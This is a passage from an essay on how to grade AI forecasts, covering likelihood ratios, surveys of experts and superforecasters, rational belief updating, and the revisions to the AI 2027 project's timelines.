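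These figures assume that the questions are independent. If two men had also bet at the same odds on another mathematics contest, and AI's result there was nearly certain to match its result in the Olympiad, multiplying the two ratios would give 4 to 1, but the second bet would have added almost no evidence. If the outcomes of every pair of n questions have the same correlation r, the average result is only as informative as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. Adding more would barely help, because the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

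### Scoring a timeline before its date

A grader can start scoring timeline forecasts long before their median dates, by comparing the probability each forecaster gave that a milestone such as AGI would not have arrived by now. Suppose one forecaster gave 30% to arrival by the end of a certain year, another gave 3%, and the year ended without it. The first had given 70% to this outcome and the second 97%, so the evidence favours the second by 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. A reader who began undecided between them would end up only 58% confident in the second.

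People who mock the first forecaster when the year ends without the milestone are therefore making too much of weak evidence. If the milestone had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the first forecaster by ten to one. But evidence from uneventful years accumulates. If the two kept giving 30% and 3% to each new year, three uneventful years would favour the second forecaster by 2.7 to 1, and nine by almost 19 to 1.

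This calculation requires a probability for each date. A median alone isn't enough, because two forecasters with a median of 2035 can assign very different probabilities to 2027.

Graders can learn more by also scoring milestones along the way, but checking them early introduces a bias. In mid-January 2026, a writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) chose five kinds of task and, for each, named one feat that they gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that they gave 20%. When the writer checked in mid-August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, finished a Pokémon game and probably made a passable visual novel from a short prompt. The writer couldn't tell whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, and was sure that none had organised a wedding. The harder mathematics forecast, a paper that a top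 journal could publish, was ambiguous because AI agents had proved new results but several people doubted that the agents could write them up well enough.

By August, a forecast with a December deadline may have come true, but it can't yet have failed. If a grader scores only the settled questions, every outcome is a "yes", and whoever gave the highest probabilities looks best. A fairer test compares the number of successes with the number the forecaster should have expected by August. If the chance of success is constant through the year, an 80% chance by December implies about 62% by mid-August, or three of the five easier tasks, which is how many the writer counted. The writer nevertheless concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than forecast. This may be right, since steadily improving technology should produce more successes late in the year than early on, but the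 count alone doesn't establish it.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest test so far of people who also gave probabilities of catastrophe. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and had experts and superforecasters explain their forecasts to each other. The Institute's 2025 figures for each question show that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

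| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results probably share a cause, so together they may favour the experts over the superforecasters by only 3 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the last column gives 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent.

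On the two climate questions, by contrast, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters and were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. One explanation is that specialists expect too much progress in their own field, and that in AI this happened to bring them closer to the truth.

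Across the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of participants from the worst, a difference that chance could easily produce. The superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm.

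A contest on AI benchmarks that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023 also suggests that superforecasters were too cautious about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The contest is only partly independent of the tournament, because both used the MATH benchmark at around the same time.

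AI researchers have sometimes overestimated the speed of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked forecasts that 352 of them made in 2016 and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one of the twelve outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals, about as many as a well-calibrated group should expect. That outcome concerned the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would beat people by the time of the check.

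### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who follow AI closely did much better on benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Most of the 421 participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

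| Question | Latest figure at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
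| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The close match on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because the later participants had seen the biggest surprise of the year before they made their forecasts. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was still open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this alone exceeded the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement, with a whole year still to go. A grader who wants to compare individuals in such a survey needs to record the day each person answered.

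The participants did worse on the effects of AI outside benchmarks. They expected revenue to double or triple, as it had been doing, but it grew nearly fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many participants doubted that models could give a novice much help in making such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have received if each had been 50%.

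Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to mean anything. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmarks and still disagree by decades about AGI. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, partly because he thinks benchmark scores are a weaker measure of progress towards human-level AI. We can't tell whether he is right from a year of accurate benchmark forecasts.

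### Two larger surveys of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute questions the panel every month, and the experts include economists, policy researchers, computer scientists and people in industry. The monthly surveys let a grader see when people changed their minds. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to use 7% of the country's electricity. Nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims that superintelligence was imminent.

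The median forecast in this survey hides wide disagreement, so scoring the experts as if they were one person reveals little about any of them. The experts' median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040 was 60%. But a tenth of the experts put that probability at 10% or less, and another tenth at 95% or more. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

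Even a published percentage can be hard to interpret, as one LEAP question shows. Panellists gave percentages for a scenario of rapid AI progress, but the question was about how a panel would later judge what had happened. An answer of 25% could mean a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will agree that progress was rapid, or certainty that a quarter of the panel will say so. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result in a way that blurred this distinction, and revised its report after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

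The other large survey covers more researchers but runs less often. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the December 2024 round. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and about 10% responded, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

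The researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But when AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the median was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, a grader could make the same researchers look foresighted or badly wrong by choosing which question to score.

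### The mathematics everyone missed

AI Impacts also asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI did it in 2026, less than two years after the survey.

In September, OpenAI's system resolved the question of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that the result covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid, while most people think of the problem without one. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, still said that the problem "has apparently been settled". Credit for the result is also disputed, because a mathematician says OpenAI began its work after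 hearing about his group's progress. The dispute matters little for the LEAP forecast, which also counted substantial assistance from AI.

Anyone who won't count a version with an outside force can look at an earlier result. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". The solutions AI had found in January to several problems posed by Paul Erdős would have been a poor basis for grading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes them as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to be an exercise from a 2012 Chinese selection test.

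The researchers' median was 28 years too late, but their Brier score depends on the probability they gave to the early years. Someone with a median of 2054 who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about 4% to a solution by September 2026, for a score of 0.92. LEAP's median expert gave 10% to a Millennium Prize problem falling by 2027 and scores 0.81. Todd, who thinks of himself as more bullish than most, gave 7% and scores 0.86. None of these scores is good, and the differences between them are small.

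Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, and Marcus was clearly wrong to dismiss him. But Todd found the forecast after the event, and with enough executives making bold statements about AI, at least one was likely to be right.

### Todd's comparison

Todd, who co-founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asked who had best predicted the 18 months up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better but had still been too slow, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

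Most of his figures come from LEAP, which he joined as a forecaster in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
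| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's unusually fast scenario, underestimated the top company's revenue. Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, however, may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

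Todd's miss on FrontierMath is odd because he had more information than the participants in the AI Digest survey, who forecast months before he did. Their median forecast was 40% by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Todd expected a lower score even by the end of 2026. The difference must lie in how he used his information, and he has identified two mistakes.

The first was about which trend to extend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This gave him a median that neither trend supported, though averaging two possibilities is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty. The faster trend continued, and he thinks he should also have given more weight to a further acceleration.

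Todd's second mistake was to treat a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. He now thinks that at the bottom of the scale it is better treated as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Starting from 2%, four gains of two points lead to 10%, while four doublings lead to 32%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, and progress usually slows near the top of a benchmark, as it did on SWE-Bench Verified, where scores fell short of the 88% that some forecasters expected.

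Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Diagnosing the mistakes is more useful than only admitting he was too slow, because each diagnosis implies a different forecast next time, and someone can check whether the change helps.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less reliable than his account of his own errors. Faster growth in AI capabilities than before 2024 could alone explain nearly all the misses he lists, and a slowdown would have reversed the ranking. He also compares central forecasts with outcomes and doesn't use a scoring rule, so his ranking doesn't account for how confident each group was.

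The case for the company leaders is the weakest part. Todd suggests readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would arrive in six to eighteen. That could be a helpful rule of thumb, but it allows a leader to be wrong by a factor of three, and Todd arrived at it after seeing the results. The leaders mostly gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute their scores. To test the rule, someone would have to write down what the leaders say now and check in eighteen months how much of it had happened.

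### From benchmarks to p(doom)

Superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than experts did, and they also underestimated AI progress more. The tournament provides little evidence that their estimates of catastrophe are also too low, because participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

That result doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. The resolved questions covered several fields, many were easy, and the participants' scores were close together, so luck probably had a large effect on the rankings. Luck of this kind makes real correlations look weaker. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and estimates of risk would appear as 0.2. The 2030 questions should give a better measure.

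There are also doubts about how seriously some participants considered AI. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten's account of the tournament, one participant wrote that he believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, though he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. Another complained that most participants who were worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. These people chose to comment, so their accounts can't show how common the problems were.

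A person's p(doom) depends on whether very capable AI arrives, and then on whether it has dangerous goals, whether people can control it, and how much damage it does if they can't. Benchmarks bear mainly on the first of these, so even a flawless record of forecasting them would leave most of a p(doom) untested. Suppose two people both raise their probability that such AI will arrive this century from 60% to 90%. One thinks it would cause a catastrophe 25% of the time, so their p(doom) rises from 15% to 22.5%. The other thinks 1%, so theirs rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. The two may have identical benchmark forecasts and scores, but the first person's p(doom) is still 25 times the second's.

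The skills involved may differ too. Superforecasters earned the name on questions such as whether a country will enter a recession next year, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such tidy questions don't reflect how messy real situations are. The *Planned Obsolescence* writer made a similar point about the ten forecasts for 2026. Tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so the writer was reluctant to raise the probability of an intelligence explosion just because AI had reached those milestones early.

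In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions that would bear on the danger itself. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and some at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Neither side changed its estimate much. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and the worried experts could largely agree on forecasts for the coming years and still differ by a factor of more than 150 on the risk by 2100.

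## Judging a forecaster who changes the date

During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to about 2030, and during 2026 he moved it most of the way back. The later date wasn't necessarily the admission of failure his critics took it for, nor is the earlier one necessarily the vindication his admirers could now claim, because anyone who learns from evidence has to change their forecasts. But people who keep putting off a failed prediction also change their dates, so a reader needs some idea of how an honest forecast should move.

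### Why revisions should be hard to predict

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance today and is sure they will give it 50% next month. Whatever makes them sure is already a reason to say 50% today. A rational forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they think next month's news is equally likely to move them to 60% or to 0%, they should say 30% now. They can be certain that their forecast will change, but they can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

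In 2022, as the crowd on Metaculus moved its date for AGI earlier, Yudkowsky accused others of breaking this rule. He complained that they were updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he said he had anticipated years before. If he could see where the crowd was heading, its forecast was too late and its members should have known it. Metaculus users replied that he could have entered a better forecast on the site but hadn't. Without one, nobody can check whether he predicted the movement or only recognised it afterwards, though this doesn't show that the crowd was behaving rationally. Rational forecasters will sometimes move in the same direction several times in a row, because a series of surprises can all point the same way.

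### How much a forecast should move

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test of rational updating in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). The grader squares each change in a forecaster's probability, including the final change to 0 or 1 when the event is settled, and adds up the squares. If the forecaster starts at p and updates rationally, the expected total is p(1 − p).

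To see why, suppose the forecaster moves from p to a new probability q. Because q equals p on average, E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p² = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)]. The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, since it is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. The expected square of each move therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When we add these expected squares over a series of moves, the intermediate terms cancel. The forecaster ends up certain, so the total is the starting p(1 − p).

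A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60%, then to 20%, then to 50% has made squared changes of 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.34. The expected total for a forecast that starts at 30% is only 0.21, and this one still has to move from 50% to 0% or 100%, which will bring the total to 0.59.

A rational forecaster could follow that path, even though it looks like overreaction to news. Suppose that from 30% the news could lead equally well to 60% or 0%, that from 60% it could lead equally well to 20% or 100%, and that from 20% it leads to 50% two times in five and otherwise to 0%. Every step satisfies the martingale rule, and the forecaster follows the erratic path 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). The test becomes useful when a grader averages the totals over many unrelated questions.

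A forecaster can also revise too little. If someone goes from 30% to 100% in ten equal steps, the squares of those changes add up to only 0.049. If their forecasts on many questions crept towards the outcome like this, they would be reacting too slowly. Yudkowsky thought the Metaculus crowd was doing this.

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended either to restate their first answer or to make rare, large changes. Copying the best forecasters' pattern won't necessarily make someone accurate. People who update often also read more about the question, and those who made small changes owed their advantage to better initial forecasts, which needed less correction.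 A large change can also be the right response to a large surprise.

### Why a median date slips by itself

A forecaster's median date for AGI can move later every year even if their view never changes, so predictable movement is not always a sign of error. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Their median date is then always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI moves it one year later.

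| Start of year, with no AGI yet | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 41% | mid-2032 |
| 2027 | 34% | mid-2033 |
| 2028 | 27% | mid-2034 |
| 2029 | 19% | mid-2035 |
| 2030 | 10% | mid-2036 |

The probabilities for a fixed date satisfy the martingale rule, although they fall in every row. At the start of 2026 there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 34%. The average, weighted by those chances, is 41%, the same as the forecaster's starting probability. The median dates don't satisfy the rule, because the table includes only the cases in which AGI hasn't arrived. The forecaster knows in advance that anyone who asks for a new median will hear a later date.

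A forecaster who says "AGI in six or seven years" year after year may therefore hold a consistent view. Their median date should slip by less than a year for each uneventful year if they think the yearly chance of AGI is rising, and by more if they think it is falling.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. The passage of time alone can't explain this, so he must have changed his mind about something. If in April he had given a 5% chance to AGI arriving in those nine months, then when it didn't arrive, his new median should have been the date by which he had previously given AGI a 52.5% chance of arriving. That date would normally be only slightly later than his old median.

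### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a year in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by about the end of 2027. When they began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. In a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, a critical LessWrong post, his co-author Eli Lifland explained that they kept 2027 because changing it would have taken a lot of work and every co-author still considered it roughly the most likely year for AI to take over coding. Each gave at least about a 20% chance of this happening by then, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%.

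*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario, gave detailed forecasts of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Neither Jurkovic nor the FutureSearch forecasters wrote the scenario, so it is a mistake to attribute the 2033 date to the people who did.

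The project has since changed its main milestone twice, which makes its dates hard to compare. It has used four:

- A superhuman coder does any coding task that a company's best engineer can do. Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of them.
- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a somewhat easier milestone.
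- A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the human researchers as well.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or outdoes the best human experts at almost any intellectual task. The project uses "AGI" to mean this.

The table combines the forecasts published with the scenario, the history Lifland compiled in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the project's later updates.

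| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change in what the date means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (story) | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2027 | Mode |
| April 2025 (forecasts) | Superhuman coder | early 2028 | 2030 | Switch from mode to median |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Median, as in all later rows |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 | |
| November 2025 | AGI | about 2030 | 2035 | |
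| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 | New, easier coding milestone |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 | New, harder milestone, assuming no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | |

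Anyone who compares the dates in a column without checking the milestones will see changes that didn't happen. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved slightly earlier between April and August 2026, but his date appears to move from mid-2028 to the end of 2028 because the later date is for a harder milestone.

### Why the dates moved later

Lifland first revised his two models in May 2025, a month after publication, in response to feedback. One model's median moved from 2027 to 2029, and the other's from 2028 to 2030. By July his AGI median had moved from 2031 to 2033. He attributed this to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

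A bigger change came on the last day of 2025, with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's median settings, one version of the old model had produced a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model produced one in December 2031. The project divided the five-year difference into rough parts:

| Reason | Effect |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
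| New estimates of model settings, mostly about how fast AI handles longer tasks | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later |

Only about 0.6 years of this came from watching AI progress, as AI was taking longer than expected to become reliable at long tasks. Much of the rest came from correcting the model. The old version ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and a coding error exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic gave an example in which the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87 but came out as 3.06. The error made the median in one of the two original models about nine months too early.

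A correction of this kind counts against the original forecast, even though nothing surprising had happened since. The mistakes were there in April 2025, and a careful reader could have found them. But forecasters can allow for errors they haven't found yet, as Lifland did. His model gave late 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published a forecast of 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong. In December he again chose a later date than his model gave, for the same reason.

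The new model was also fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the model has 33 settings. Changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle comes more easily than the last, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When one uncertain setting can shift the date this much, a reader shouldn't give too much weight to a revision of two or three years in either direction.

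### The charge that Kokotajlo postponed the forecast

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that he now said "around 2030". Gary Marcus and Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, treated this as a postponement. Krishnan argued that AI 2027 should change its name if its forecasters now expected 2030.

Newspapers covered the story after the December model came out. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". HotNews.ro, relaying the article, reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence.

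The project replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which contains Lifland's history of the forecasts and identifies three errors in the coverage. Several newspapers had implied that the group was confident about 2027, which it had never been. They had also compared the mode of the old forecast with a date that the new model produced from median settings, and had attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the settings were Lifland's. In the comments, a member of the project reported having contacted every publication and received only one reply, which denied that anything was wrong.

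Kokotajlo's median for AI that takes over coding had moved from early 2028 to late 2029, and Lifland's from 2030 to 2032. Each had moved by about two years, while the press had made it sound like four or five. The real change was somewhat larger than two years, because the later dates were for an automated coder, which is easier to build than the superhuman coder in the earlier forecasts. For AGI, Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. "Delays timeline" therefore described the direction fairly, but the newspapers were wrong about where the forecasters had started, how far they had moved, and who had given which date.

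The project caused some of the confusion itself. It conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and its website had used Lifland's settings by default. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the project added a paragraph to the introduction of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was the most likely year and that the medians were later. Before that, readers had to find this in a footnote or elsewhere.

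The title *AI 2027* is the hardest part to defend. *Comments on AI 2027* objected to it as soon as the scenario appeared, arguing that if the forecasters' medians were right, 2027 would end without a superhuman coder and the public would dismiss their warning just before it was needed. Lifland defended the choice of year, but sympathised with the worry about credibility and thought that they perhaps should have set the story later. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten at the launch that readers should perhaps think of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought slower progress considerably more likely. Such a scenario is reasonable to write about, but the title suggests a prediction.

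Kokotajlo and his co-authors can reply that every scenario has to happen in some year, and that almost any detailed story is unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story, because exact goals are hard to predict. But the scenario's introduction also called it a "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as its goal, so a reader could understandably mistake the year in the title for a central estimate. Krishnan's objection to the name was fair, but calling the change a failed prediction was premature, because 2027 hadn't begun.

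### Why the dates moved earlier again

Before changing its forecasts again, the AI Futures Project compared events with its AI 2027 scenario. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had full coding automation arriving at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the date to mid-2028.

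The 65% is an average of very different results. In the story, AI rose from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while in the story the leader was three to nine months ahead. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging within each category first, so that computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, wouldn't dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

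The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. It pointed out that, by the project's own estimate, AI was speeding up research only 17% as much as predicted. A member of the project answered that the revenue of the leading companies had since risen above the prediction. Revenue is some evidence of usefulness, but the story depends on AI accelerating AI research, so the 17% was more worrying for anyone who expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

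In the December 2025 post, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing towards shorter timelines, and that he planned to revise his forecast within a few months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who follows the martingale rule can't say this, because expecting to move earlier is a reason to move now. Perhaps he was leaving the private information out of his public forecast until he knew more, in which case the December forecast wasn't quite what he believed.

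In April 2026 Kokotajlo did move his forecast earlier, by about a year and a half, and so did Lifland. The AI Futures Project published the reasons. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was doubling faster than the two had assumed, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought AI would need to complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. This second change is a judgment about what the milestone requires, and such changes deserve close attention because they can move a date without any change in the speed of progress.

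In August the AI Futures Project added two ways of forecasting coding automation, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo got similar dates from these and the older method, which made him somewhat more confident. The project also put the pace of progress at 70–90% of the story's, up from 65%. Part of that rise may have come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the count, including the one about SWE-bench Verified that had gone badly.

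The August update also clarified that the forecasts assumed AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Before that, some forecasters had assumed this, while others had meant to predict what would actually happen, including any slowdowns. For anyone in the second group, adopting the new assumption would have moved the date earlier without any new evidence about AI.

On 5 November, METR published its investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland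 moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

A surprise that large should move a forecast a long way, but it should also raise doubts about the measurement. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and a report like METR's was five times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. They should now give it about 17%. A report 24 times as likely would bring them to 50%. One of the project's methods doesn't allow for the report being wrong. It keeps only the model runs that match the 1.7 and gets a median of February 2027. The forecasters also couldn't settle on why their model had been so wrong, which is another reason to be wary of this result. Their simpler methods, some of which don't use METR's estimate, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. This evidence justified a large move towards earlier dates, but it supports a median inside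 2027 less securely than one before 2029.

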